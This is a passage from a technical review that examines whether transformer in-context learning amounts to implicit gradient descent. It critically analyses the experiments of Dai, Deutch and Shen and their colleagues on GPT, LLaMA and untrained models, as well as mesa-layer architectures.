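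It also counts against a rival explanation based on induction heads, two-layer circuits known from language models. An induction head finds earlier elements similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. Its first layer copies neighbouring elements together in the same way, but its second layer needs a sharp softmax to pick out the best match. This lookup gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because close matches become rare. Least squares doesn't have this problem if the context grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

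For the seven-layer transformer, the comparison algorithm had six steps that transform the element and one gradient step. Its error was almost the same as the network's at every context length. But if the first layer only copies, six layers are left for the algorithm's seven steps, so a close match in error doesn't establish what each layer does.

### Regression without regression training

Next-element prediction also resembles language model training in that neither trains the network to learn from solved examples. The researchers tested whether the trained seven-layer network could do so anyway by giving it ordinary regression prompts, in which the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are unrelated and each input is followed by its target. The network's error fell as the number of examples grew.

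The network's first layer binds every pair of neighbours, so besides the correct pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) it creates the false pair (y₁, x₂). A sequence of n examples produces n − 1 false pairs. The network's error rose briefly before it fell, and a least-squares model fitted to the same mixture of true and false pairs had a similar error curve. Adding a learned separator token after each example improved the predictions considerably.

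This shared mistake supports the idea that the network binds neighbouring elements into pairs and then fits a linear model to them, and it is stronger evidence than shared success would be. It doesn't show that the network fits the model by gradient descent, because any least-squares method would make the same mistake.

The choice of data also favours this outcome, because least squares is close to the best method for linear dynamical systems. The researchers found similar results for nonlinear systems, where the early MLPs learned features in which the rule becomes linear. There is no comparable guarantee that least squares is the right way to predict text.

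### Least squares as a building block

If trained transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves it directly should be useful. The researchers designed such a "mesa-layer", which fits a linear map from all the keys so far to their values and applies it to the query. One softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted the synthetic sequences better than the seven-layer transformer. Mesa-layers also did better than linear attention in small language models, but the researchers acknowledged that this doesn't show what standard transformers do.

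The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one by one, which made training slow. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, developed a version that uses the conjugate gradient method to solve the least-squares problems for many positions in parallel. They trained language models with 140 million to 1 billion weights. These predicted text better than other models whose memory does not grow with the text, but they needed more computation and were still worse than transformers at recalling details from the context. The results are evidence that building in-context least squares into a language model helps it predict text, but they do not show whether ordinary language models learn to solve least squares in context.

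## GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues were the first to test the gradient-descent explanation on language models trained on ordinary text rather than on regression tasks or artificial sequences. In December 2022 they took two pretrained GPT models and compared the effects of putting examples in the prompt and of fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the same examples. They concluded that in-context learning is a kind of implicit fine-tuning. The two resemble each other somewhat, but most of the resemblance can be explained without gradient descent.

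### Where the "meta-gradients" come from

Dai and colleagues first remove the softmax and the constant that scales the scores, and describe the result as a relaxed form of attention for qualitative analysis. They then separate the examples from the query text.

Let the columns of X be the vectors of the query text's tokens, and the columns of X′ those of the example tokens. For an attention query q, the head's output is then

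W_V X(W_K X)ᵀq + W_V X′(W_K X′)ᵀq

The first term is what the head would produce with no examples (zero-shot). Dai and colleagues call its matrix W_ZSL and treat it as the starting weights. The matrix in the second term, ΔW_ICL, is the implicit weight update.

They call the values of the example tokens meta-gradients but don't identify a loss that would produce these gradients. Every token has a value, so the template word "Sentence" supplies a meta-gradient just as the label "positive" does.

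Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, call the comparison "more of a formal resemblance" and supply the missing loss. They also keep the softmax. There is a feature map φ for which φ(k)·φ(q) equals exp(k·q), so a softmax head is a linear model of the features. One gradient step with learning rate η on

L(W) = −(1/ηD) Σᵢ vᵢᵀWφ(kᵢ)

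reproduces what the examples add to the head's output. Here D is the total that the softmax divides by. Like the losses for linear attention, this one has the head's own values as its targets, not the labels of the task. D also depends on the query, so every query has a slightly different loss.

Such a loss had to exist, because any weight change can be written as a gradient step on a loss made up for the purpose, as the construction in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) shows.

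Dai and colleagues write fine-tuning in the same form. If training changes the key and value matrices by ΔW_K and ΔW_V, the head's output becomes

(W_V + ΔW_V) XXᵀ (W_K + ΔW_K)ᵀq = (W_ZSL + ΔW_FT) q

They say that ΔW_ICL and ΔW_FT can both be regarded as gradient descent. Multiplying out the brackets shows how different the two are:

ΔW_FT = ΔW_V XXᵀW_Kᵀ + W_V XXᵀΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_V XXᵀΔW_Kᵀ

Every term of the fine-tuning update contains X, so fine-tuning changes how the head processes the query text, while ΔW_ICL contains only example tokens and leaves this processing unchanged. Fine-tuning also takes its gradient steps on W_K and W_V, not on W_ZSL. The two changes could still have similar effects, but the algebra gives no reason to expect this.

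### The set-up

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models from the fairseq library, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. In SST2, SST5 and MR, the models label film reviews by sentiment. In Subj they label sentences as subjective or objective, in AGNews they label news items by topic, and in CB they judge whether one statement follows from another. Each model was tested first zero-shot, then with up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning on the same examples, with none in the prompt.

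Fine-tuning was made as similar to in-context learning as possible. It changed only the key and value matrices, took one step per example, and went through the examples once, in prompt order and with the same template. The objective was the usual next-token prediction.

For each dataset, they tried seven random seeds for drawing the examples and kept the one with the best in-context accuracy on the validation set. They also used validation accuracy to choose the learning rate for fine-tuning, from 36 values between 0.0001 and 0.9. On SST5, none of the 36 improved the smaller model, so they searched more finely and settled on 0.00016. For AGNews the rate was 0.2, over a thousand times larger.

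Dai and colleagues list four properties that in-context learning shares with this kind of fine-tuning: both perform gradient descent, learn from the same examples, take them in the same order, and act on attention keys and values. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, correctly objects that the researchers set these properties to be the same. The first property is the hypothesis itself, and the other three are sensible controls, not findings.

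Fine-tuning under these restrictions improved the models only slightly. On SST2 it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while putting examples in the prompt raised it to 92.7%. If attention performs gradient descent on the examples, its steps must be far more effective than these fine-tuning steps.

The averages over the six datasets, from the revised version of May 2023, are:

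| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Cosine between changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention maps after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to training tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

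### Corrected predictions

The first measure is the share of queries that the model gets right with examples in the prompt, out of those it gets wrong zero-shot but right after fine-tuning. The averages are high, at 85.6% and 89.4%, but a method that is usually right will score highly on this measure even if it has little in common with fine-tuning.

SST2 has 872 validation sentences. The smaller model gets 257 wrong zero-shot and 64 wrong with examples in the prompt. In-context learning therefore corrected at least 193 of the original 257 mistakes, or 75%. If fine-tuning had corrected a random selection of the 257, we would expect a recall of at least 75%. We would expect about 93% if the 64 mistakes were also equally likely to fall on sentences the zero-shot model got right and sentences it got wrong. The reported recall is 91.8%.

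To detect a real overlap, we would need to know how often in-context learning corrects the errors that fine-tuning doesn't, which Dai and colleagues don't report. Their measure, recall, also covers only the errors that fine-tuning corrects. On SST2, fine-tuning had a net gain of about 30 sentences and in-context learning had a net gain of 193, so recall could be perfect even if fine-tuning missed most of the sentences that in-context learning corrected.

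The harder datasets are better evidence because high accuracy can't explain their results. In the December 2022 version, which used some different learning rates, the smaller model's in-context accuracy on SST5 was only 45%, yet in-context learning correctly answered 70% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. On CB the figures were 57% and 92%, although CB has just 56 validation examples and 92% probably means 11 out of 12. But weak fine-tuning probably corrects the queries the zero-shot model nearly got right, and almost any helpful change would correct those first.

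### Changes in attention output

The second measure compares how in-context learning and fine-tuning change the model's attention outputs. At each layer, Dai and colleagues took the attention output at the last token of the query under each method and subtracted the zero-shot output. They calculated the cosine between the two changes and averaged it over queries and layers. For the smaller model, the average ranged from 0.080 on SST5 to 0.281 on AGNews.

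These vectors have about 2,000 entries. The cosine between two unrelated random vectors of that size is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so chance does not explain an average of 0.186. But a cosine of 0.186 is still an angle of 79 degrees, and the best-fitting multiple of one change would account for about 3.5% of the other's squared length.

A single shared direction could produce a cosine of this size. If 19% of each change's squared length lies along one common direction and the rest of the two changes is orthogonal, the cosine is 0.19. Both methods show the model the same template 32 times, so the common direction might represent only that a sentiment label comes next, which would not show how the model arrived at that prediction.

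Random changes are a weak baseline. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argues that a random change usually makes a model worse, while fine-tuning and in-context learning both make it better, and that helpful changes may resemble each other more than they resemble noise. A stronger baseline would be another helpful change, such as a written instruction in the prompt or fine-tuning on the same template with the labels shuffled.

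There is also a problem with the calculation. In the revised version, Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, show that this can create similarity out of nothing. Let the zero-shot output z have length 1, and add two unrelated random changes r and r′, each with a squared length of 3 and at right angles to z. Both new outputs have length 2. After scaling, the changes are

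(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2

(z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both changes now contain −z, and their cosine is 1/4, higher than the average that Dai and colleagues reported for either model. The random changes that Dai and colleagues tested scored about 0, so they evidently didn't share the −z term and couldn't be used to detect the problem.

When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, they got an average of 0.187 with the scaling and 0.102 without it. On Subj, the cosine fell from 0.18 to 0.06 without the scaling. The two versions of the original paper differ similarly. The definition in the first version doesn't mention scaling, and the result for Subj was 0.070. The revised version includes the scaling, with the same seed and learning rate for Subj, and the result is 0.191, though other details of the fine-tuning may have changed as well. More seriously, Deutch and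 colleagues also found that untrained models score about as high.

An average similarity of 0.19 across layers could mean 0.19 in every layer, or 0.38 in half of them and zero in the rest. In the first version of their paper, Dai and colleagues plotted the similarity for each layer separately, using 50 queries per dataset. It fluctuated in the lower layers and was steadily larger in the higher ones. They suggest that the effects of the implicit updates accumulate from lower to higher layers.

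That is possible, but both methods often lead to the same answer, so we would expect their activations to become more alike in the layers nearer the output, whatever happened in the lower layers. The pattern also fits the derivation poorly. The agreement is least consistent around the lowest layer, which is the only one where the derivation cleanly splits attention into a zero-shot part and a part from the examples.

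### Attention to the query text

For the third measure, Dai and colleagues compared the last token's attention scores, before the softmax, with and without examples in the prompt. They calculated the cosine between the two sets of scores before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger one.

More than half of each increase comes from AGNews, where the learning rate was 0.2. In the smaller model, the cosine rose from 0.152 to 0.496 on AGNews but only from 0.391 to 0.404 on SST5. In the larger model, it stayed at 0.687 on SST2 and fell slightly on CB.

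Deutch and colleagues object that this measure compares the attention scores, not the changes in them. When the learning rate is tiny, fine-tuning leaves the scores nearly the same, so the cosine barely changes even if fine-tuning shifts them in exactly the right direction. Comparing the changes instead, they found an average cosine of 0.267 for the smaller model, which makes the case for similarity somewhat stronger.

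Using scores from before the softmax causes another problem. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the attention weights, but it can change the cosine. For example, the scores (1, 2) and (−2, −1) give the same attention weights, but their cosine is −0.8.

This measure is also an odd test of the derivation. To compare lists of equal length, Dai and colleagues left out attention to the example tokens and kept only attention to the query text. According to the derivation, all the learning happens through attention to the example tokens, and attention to the query text belongs to the fixed starting weights W_ZSL. Yet even before fine-tuning, the cosine between the scores with and without examples was only about 0.34. Adding examples clearly changes attention to the query text too, partly through the layers below and perhaps partly because the text now sits at later positions,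 so W_ZSL doesn't stay fixed.

### Attention to the training tokens

Dai and colleagues added the last measure in the revised version to test whether in-context learning and fine-tuning rely on the same training tokens. For in-context learning, they took the attention weights from the last query token to every example token at each layer and summed them over heads.

A fine-tuned model has no example tokens in its prompt to attend to, so Dai and colleagues used the dual form to construct a substitute for attention to those tokens, treating W_ZSL as the trained linear layer and attention queries as its inputs. They recorded the attention queries of the training tokens and took their dot products with the attention query of the last token, again summing over heads.

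They then compared the two rankings of the training tokens with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of pairs of tokens that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The averages of 0.193 and 0.214 mean that the two rankings agree on about 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

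The substitute has very little to do with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does not change the query matrix, so it can't affect these dot products in the lowest layer, and in higher layers it affects them only through changes in the layers below. The correlation could be much the same without any gradient steps. It may largely reflect the template, because the last token of the prompt is often a colon, and both its attention and its query vector could single out the earlier colons, which come just before the labels.

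The ranking by dot products also leaves out the error signals. In a gradient step, a training token's influence is its error signal times its dot product with the query, so a token with no error has no influence, however similar it is to the query.

### Activations and weight changes

All four measures compare predictions, activations or attention. None compares ΔW_ICL with ΔW_FT, although the derivation gives a formula for each. Similar activations wouldn't show that the matrices are similar. Since the experiments use softmax attention, they don't test whether the linear approximation is accurate. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism of standard attention may be more complex, and that they studied only classification and models of up to 2.7 billion weights.

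Shen and colleagues take Dai and colleagues to claim that in-context learning is equivalent to implicit fine-tuning in pretrained models. Dai and colleagues' own wording is a little weaker. They say it is reasonable to *understand* in-context learning as "a kind of implicit finetuning". The measurements are too weak to support equivalence, since equivalent methods would have cosines near 1. They are compatible with the weaker claim, but they would be equally compatible with many other ways of learning the same task from the same examples.

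### Attention with momentum

Dai and colleagues also tried to use their explanation to build a better model. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step of gradient descent. If attention values are meta-gradients, they reasoned, a fading sum of earlier values might improve attention. For the token at position t, their version computes

output = softmax attention + Σᵢ ηᵗ⁻ⁱvᵢ

where the sum runs over all earlier tokens and η is now a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the value one token back gets a weight of 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on.

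They trained two models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with the extra term and one without. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the term lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.14 to 15.02. Gains on shorter texts were similarly small. Average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 6.3 points on IMDB film reviews.

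Dai and colleagues count this as further support for their explanation, but it adds little because the result would be unsurprising even if the explanation were wrong. The extra term favours recent tokens, and they themselves mention earlier work showing that this helps language models. With one training run of each kind, some of the difference could also be chance.

The analogy with momentum isn't exact either. In the dual form, momentum would average the outer products vᵢkᵢᵀ, so each value's influence would still depend on how well its key matches the query. The new term averages only the values, and gives a token ten places back the same weight whatever the query is. *Momentum Transformer* (2022), published four months earlier, is closer to the dual form because it applies momentum to the running state of linear attention, which is the sum of those products. Its method was designed to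 bring the performance of linear attention closer to that of softmax attention, and didn't rely on a theory of in-context learning.

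## The same comparison repeated with untrained models and layer-by-layer training

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning only in trained models, and used random vectors as the baseline for changes in attention output. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger baselines in a paper that appeared in November 2023 and at NAACL 2024. They found that untrained models with random weights get similarity scores comparable to those of trained models. They also found that fine-tuning resembles in-context learning more closely, at least in some respects, when each layer is updated using its own prediction instead of the model's final one.

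They kept most of the original set-up: the GPT model with 1.3 billion weights, the six classification datasets, up to 32 solved examples per task, and fine-tuning of only the key and value matrices. They criticised the original comparison of attention outputs for its scaling, and the original comparison of attention scores for ignoring how the scores change.

### Why random weights can give a positive cosine

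An untrained transformer with the same architecture as a trained one can't label film reviews, even with solved examples in the prompt. Adding the examples still changes its activations, and so does fine-tuning it on them. Deutch and colleagues found that these two changes are about as similar as in a trained model, where the average cosine for attention outputs was 0.187. A score of that size therefore isn't evidence that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, because the untrained model gets a comparable score without any in-context learning.

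Part of the explanation is the scaling, which makes every change point partly away from the zero-shot output z.

The softmax can have a similar effect without any scaling. Its weights sum to one, so attention to the examples reduces attention to the query text. If a head in the lowest layer gives a fraction a of its attention to the examples, its output changes from z to (1 − a)z + am, where m is the weighted average of the examples' values, ignoring the change in the query's position. The difference is a(m − z), which includes −az whatever the examples are about. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so with 32 examples, each as long as the query, a is about 97%. If fine-tuning also happens to shrink the head's output, the two changes will be similar for reasons unrelated to the task.

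The inputs also affect both methods, which pass the same example tokens and template through the same matrices. The residual stream carries any shared change in a low layer to the layers above, so a single coincidence can raise the score in many layers. The control experiment doesn't show which of these effects matters most.

Trained and untrained models may get similar scores for different reasons, and the shared part of the change may be useful only in the trained ones. A cosine can't show whether this is true. A better test would be to add only the shared part to the zero-shot activations and check whether the predictions improve.

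The same problem affects claims based only on the existence of an implicit weight update. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive such updates for any prompt and any weights. They acknowledge that at initialisation there is no meaningful learning to compare these updates with.

### Layer causality

Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in where a layer's change gets its information. Take a model with three layers and consider the change at layer 2:

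| Can the change at layer 2 depend on this? | Attending to the examples | Back-propagation |
|---|---|---|
| The example tokens, including the labels | yes | yes |
| The weights of layer 1 | yes | yes |
| The weights of layer 2 | yes | yes |
| The weights of layer 3 | no | yes |
| The output matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into word scores | no | yes |
| The error of the model's final prediction | no | yes |

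Deutch and colleagues call this restriction on the forward pass layer causality. Suppose each of three layers multiplies its input by one number. The input is 1, the target is 3, and the first two layers both multiply by 1. If layer 3 multiplies by 2, the output is 2, which is too low, so gradient descent on the squared error raises the number in layer 2. If layer 3 multiplies by −2, the output is −2, and gradient descent lowers the number in layer 2. Layer 2 has the same input and weight in both cases, so it computes the same output, but its gradients have opposite signs.

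Pretraining could get around this by building some information about layer 3's weights into layer 2, since those weights stay fixed afterward. In the example, layer 2 would only need a copy of the number 2 or −2, but in a real model it would have to reproduce much of what the higher layers do with each prompt.

Deutch and colleagues argue that a layer able to approximate the final error would be a better predictor than the last layer. This argument is slightly too strong for solved examples, because their labels are in the prompt and later tokens can attend to them. But to compute the error, layer 2 would still need the model's final prediction for each example, and then the higher layers would have little left to do. Deutch and colleagues don't rule out such solutions, and they mention a construction in which a modified transformer trains a smaller model inside itself, but they think a simpler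 procedure is much more likely.

None of this counts against the regression constructions of von Oswald and colleagues, where the simulated model is a small linear one and the tokens carry its errors from each layer to the next. Layer causality is a problem for Dai and colleagues' claim that attention in GPT models imitates gradient descent on the transformer's *own* weights.

### Layer-causal gradient descent

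Deutch and colleagues changed fine-tuning so that it respects this restriction. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Run the example through the model.
2. At every layer, apply the model's output matrix to the state after attention. This matrix normally receives only the last layer's vector. Applying it earlier, a technique called early exit, gives each layer its own prediction of the next token.
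3. For each of these predictions, compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Add up the losses over all tokens and layers.
4. Take a gradient step on the key and value matrices, treating the inputs and attention queries of each layer as constants. No gradient can then pass from one layer to another, so each layer's loss changes only that layer's matrices. The output matrix stays fixed.

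The procedure computes the losses from the lowest layer up. It then takes a single step on their sum, which updates every layer independently of the others, before moving on to the next example.

The justification for early exit is that language models seem to refine their prediction gradually, so the output matrix can show an intermediate version of it. If this matrix gives token w the score u_w·h, where h is the layer's output, then the layer's error signal is

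e = η (u_next − Σ p_w u_w)

Here p_w is the probability that the layer gives to token w, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the next word is "positive" and the layer gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of one half each. The error signal is then η/2 times (the vector for "positive" minus the vector for "negative"). The formula uses nothing from higher layers except the output matrix, which is normally at the top of the model.

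Researchers have not yet shown that attention can carry out this procedure. Deutch and colleagues present it as a middle-ground solution, and say they considered only whether the information is available at a layer, not whether the model could implement the procedure efficiently. The formula suggests at least two difficulties. The error for a token depends on the next token, which the causal mask hides at that position, so a lower layer would first have to copy information forward. The probabilities also require a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which an attention layer doesn't normally compute.

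### How much the similarity rises

Averaged over the six datasets, the cosines with in-context learning were:

| What the cosine compares | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output (scaled) | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.267 | 0.336 |
| Attention scores themselves | 0.435 | 0.283 |

For attention outputs, the layer-causal version scored higher on all six datasets, with gains ranging from 0.09–0.11 on SST5 to 0.18–0.35 on Subj. For changes in attention scores, it scored higher on every dataset except AGNews, where the cosine similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.43. Deutch and colleagues suspect that AGNews differs because its texts are too long for the model's context.

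Before any fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues measured an average of 0.338 for the model in the last row of the table, so layer-causal training apparently left its attention scores less like those of in-context learning than they were before.

A change can point in a better direction and still have this effect if it is too large. Suppose the zero-shot scores are (1, 0) and the in-context scores are (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. Fine-tuning that adds (−0.4, 0.2) to the zero-shot scores raises the cosine to 0.89. Adding ten times as much gives (−3, 2) and lowers the cosine to −0.20.

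The layer-causal gradients were probably too large for the learning rates. Deutch and colleagues used rates that Dai and colleagues had tuned for ordinary fine-tuning, which put the layer-causal method at a disadvantage. Ordinary gradients usually shrink on their way down to the lower layers, while layer-causal gradients start from a new error at each layer. That error tends to be large in the lower layers because pretraining didn't train them to make predictions directly. For example, the whole model may easily predict "through" after "I laughed all the way", but the first layer may not. When Deutch and colleagues limited the size of the gradients on Subj, the cosine between the attention scores rose from 0.27 to 0.42. That is above the 0.38 of the model without fine-tuning but below the 0.49 of ordinary fine-tuning.

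Larger changes may also have inflated the result for attention outputs, because those figures use the scaled version of the measure. In the earlier example of two unrelated changes, scaling alone produced a cosine of 0.25. If the fine-tuning change had been only 0.75 times as long as the zero-shot output, the cosine would have been 0.16, so a rise of that amount could come from size alone. On Subj, limiting the gradients left the score at about 0.35, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. The changes in attention scores are better evidence because they don't have this scaling problem, but they showed a smaller gain.

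The results vary by layer. For attention outputs, the layer-causal version did better in every layer except 1, 3 and the last. We would expect little advantage in the last layer, since there is hardly anything above it for a gradient to depend on. But by the same reasoning, the advantage should be greatest in the lowest layers, which include layers 1 and 3. The poor early predictions of these layers may explain this. For changes in attention scores, the layer-causal version did better in most of the first half of the model, while ordinary fine-tuning did much better in layers 12 to 17.

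### What a cosine of 0.3 leaves open

In absolute terms, both procedures are far from in-context learning. A cosine of 0.279 is an angle of about 74 degrees, and the best-fitting multiple of one change accounts for about 8% of the other's squared length. Up to twelve mutually perpendicular changes could each have a cosine of 0.279 with the same in-context change. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know what score would be good enough.

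They also compared the changes in attention scores that the two kinds of fine-tuning produced. They expected the layer-causal version to be an approximation of ordinary gradient descent that takes less compute, but for most datasets the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The two procedures therefore resemble in-context learning in largely different ways. If every layer had the average values, with a cosine of 0.15 between the procedures, the best mixture of their changes would score about 0.40, higher than either one alone, but this would not show that attention performs such a mixture.

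The low cosine also makes both scores harder to explain by a single direction, such as one that represents the template. With the same average values, that direction would have to make up about 60% of the squared length of the in-context change.

The rise gives some support to a local learning rule, in which each layer reduces an error of its own, over the gradient of the whole network's loss. It at least shows that the resemblance doesn't depend on back-propagation through the whole model. But there is a simpler explanation that involves no errors. Layer-causal training pushes each layer's output towards the vectors of the correct next words, and an attention head that copies the label "positive" from similar reviews would push the output in much the same direction. Examples that a layer already predicts correctly could distinguish the two explanations, because their error signal is close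 to zero but a copying head would still copy their labels.

### Later work on the layer-wise idea

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*, reached a similar idea from theory. They show, with no assumptions about the weights, that in-context learning in one linearised attention layer is equivalent to a gradient step on a specific dataset. They find that in-context learning with several layers resembles greedy layer-wise training, which usually means training one layer at a time from the bottom up. They also extend the theory to models with a causal mask.

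This supports the layer-wise part of the idea but is weaker evidence about learning. A forward pass computes its layers in order, so any implicit update has to be layer-wise. Dherin and colleagues likewise compute each layer's update from that layer's own input. An equivalence that holds for all weights also holds for random ones, so it can't explain why only trained models learn from their prompts.

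More recent experiments compare in-context learning with ordinary fine-tuning instead of layer-causal fine-tuning, and find large differences inside the models. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on pairs of whole numbers below 100. A straight line divided the pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". With up to 200 examples per class, the two methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs.

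In the fine-tuned model, the activations in the middle layers collapsed into two opposite clusters, one for each label. When the model was given examples in the prompt instead, the activations kept much more information about the individual inputs. Confavreux and colleagues saw the same contrast in Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning with low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change, reduced the collapse but didn't remove it. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that fine-tuning and prompting with examples create very different internal structures on a question-answering task.

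Layer-causal training might well make this mismatch worse, because it trains even the lowest layers to predict the label directly. We expect this to make the activations collapse earlier in the network, whereas in-context learning mostly avoids the collapse.

In-context learning and gradient descent also differ in how they respond to the order of the examples. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, Llama3-8B ignored the numbers and gave every query the label that came next in the pattern. Shen and colleagues had objected that gradient descent on all examples at once gives the same result in any order, while in-context learning doesn't. Deutch and colleagues considered order only in reply to this objection, answering that one can train on the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues did. The result then depends on order, but a model that is trained on each example separately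 still has no way to learn that the labels alternate. Layer-causal training has the same limitation, because it changes how errors reach the layers but not which text the model is given at each step.

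## LLaMA-7B outputs compared with those of fine-tuned copies

Similar activations are hard to interpret, so it helps to compare outputs too. If examples in the prompt act like gradient descent, a model prompted with them should give the same next-word probabilities as a copy fine-tuned on them. Shen and colleagues ran this test in October 2023 on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta pretrained on ordinary text, and found large differences. The work appeared at ICML 2024 as a position paper, and much of it consists of arguments, some much stronger than others.

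### Training on tasks and training on text

Shen and colleagues object that most evidence that attention performs gradient descent comes from transformers trained on the same kind of task they are tested on. These transformers can also rely on every prompt being a list of solved examples followed by a query, a form that is rare in LLaMA-7B's training text.

They are right that these experiments can't establish anything about LLaMA. The gap between the experiments and LLaMA is slightly narrower than they suggest, because von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found that transformers trained only to predict the next element of a sequence could also do regression from a prompt. But those sequences followed simple mathematical rules, unlike the web pages LLaMA was trained on.

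### Objections to the hand-built weights

Shen and colleagues also argue that the weights in the one-step construction look nothing like those of a real model.

The projection matrix is η/N times the identity, where N is the number of examples. One objection is that a model with fixed weights cannot adjust this matrix to N, and that the entries become infinite when N is zero. The case of zero examples is harmless because there is nothing to multiply. The dependence on N is a real limitation of linear attention, where a fixed matrix makes the update twice as large when there are twice as many examples. But language models use softmax attention, whose weights always sum to one. If a head spreads its attention evenly over N examples, each gets a weight of 1/N, so the projection matrix doesn't need to depend on N.

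Another objection is about sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. If LLaMA's 4,096-dimensional vectors served as both inputs and targets, the constructed key and query matrices would each have 8,192 rows and columns. Only 4,096 of the 67 million entries in each matrix would be non-zero, a sparsity above 99.99%. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. Exact zeros are unlikely in a trained model, so Shen and colleagues counted weights below a small threshold. They found far fewer in LLaMA and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, than the construction would have.

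Sparsity depends on the coordinates, so this isn't a fair test. For tokens (x, y), where x and y are single numbers, the constructed key matrix is [1 0; 0 0], which keeps x and erases y. If we rotate all the tokens, keys and queries by 45 degrees, the matrix that does the same job is [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5]. It has no zeros, but every dot product between a key and a query is unchanged. Nothing in training pushes the model to keep inputs and targets in separate coordinates, so even a model that performed exactly this step could have dense matrices.

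The construction can also lose its sparsity without a rotation, because the best single layer for correlated inputs performs preconditioned gradient descent, and its preconditioner can fill a quarter of the query matrix. A fairer test would use properties that rotations preserve, such as the singular values of the combined key-query matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. In the plain construction, half of these values are equal and the rest are zero. Even with this test, averaging over whole layers could miss a gradient step that used only a few heads.

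The last objection is that in-context learning persists while the weights change. Shen and colleagues tested versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, with eight examples in the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed on the four datasets, although the key, query and value matrices kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, so a proof for one set can't show that real models perform gradient descent.

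That conclusion is right, but it isn't evidence against gradient descent. As the rotated matrices show, infinitely many sets of weights carry out the same step. Pretraining also changes weights for reasons unrelated to in-context learning, and the average change in a matrix doesn't show how the part used for in-context learning changed.

### The order of the examples

The strongest theoretical argument in the paper is about order. Shen and colleagues call a learning algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if, for any examples and any query x, the model with the examples in its prompt gives the same output as the trained model without them. Let A and B be two orders of the same examples. Write M(A, x) for the output of the original model when it reads the examples in order A before x, and M_A(x) for the output of the copy trained on them in that order. Equivalence means that

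M(A, x) = M_A(x)

M(B, x) = M_B(x)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

M(A, x) − M(B, x) = M_A(x) − M_B(x)

so the two methods must be equally sensitive to order. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before it changes any weights. The sum is the same in any order, so the right side is zero. The left side usually isn't, because the causal mask hides later examples from earlier ones. Full-batch gradient descent therefore can't be equivalent to in-context learning in such a model.

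This proof is valid, but it uses only the fact that the algorithm's result doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so it equally rules out least squares, ridge regression and exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable examples. It also rules out only exact equivalence, and a model could still approximate any of these methods, with some sensitivity to order as an error in the approximation.

Gradient descent that updates the weights after each example depends on the order of the examples, and the theorem doesn't exclude it. Shen and colleagues' evidence against this version is only empirical. They gave LLaMA-7B the same eight AGNews examples in ten of the 40,320 possible orders, computed how much each vocabulary token's probability varied across the ten, and combined the results. They did the same for copies of the model trained with full-batch gradient descent, with stochastic gradient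 descent (SGD), which updates after each small batch, and with Adam, a common variant that rescales each weight's step.

In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the three. The result was similar for batches of one, two and four examples, for training only part of the model, and for two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

However, the comparison favours this outcome because training made 200 passes through the examples, with the first measurement after 20, and repetition removes order effects. In the regression example used above for causal attention, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have targets 2 and 3. If each update fits the newest example exactly, the prediction for the query (1, 2) after one pass is 3.5 or 5, depending on the order. After two passes it is 3.75 or 4.5, and the difference halves with each further pass, falling to about three millionths after 20.

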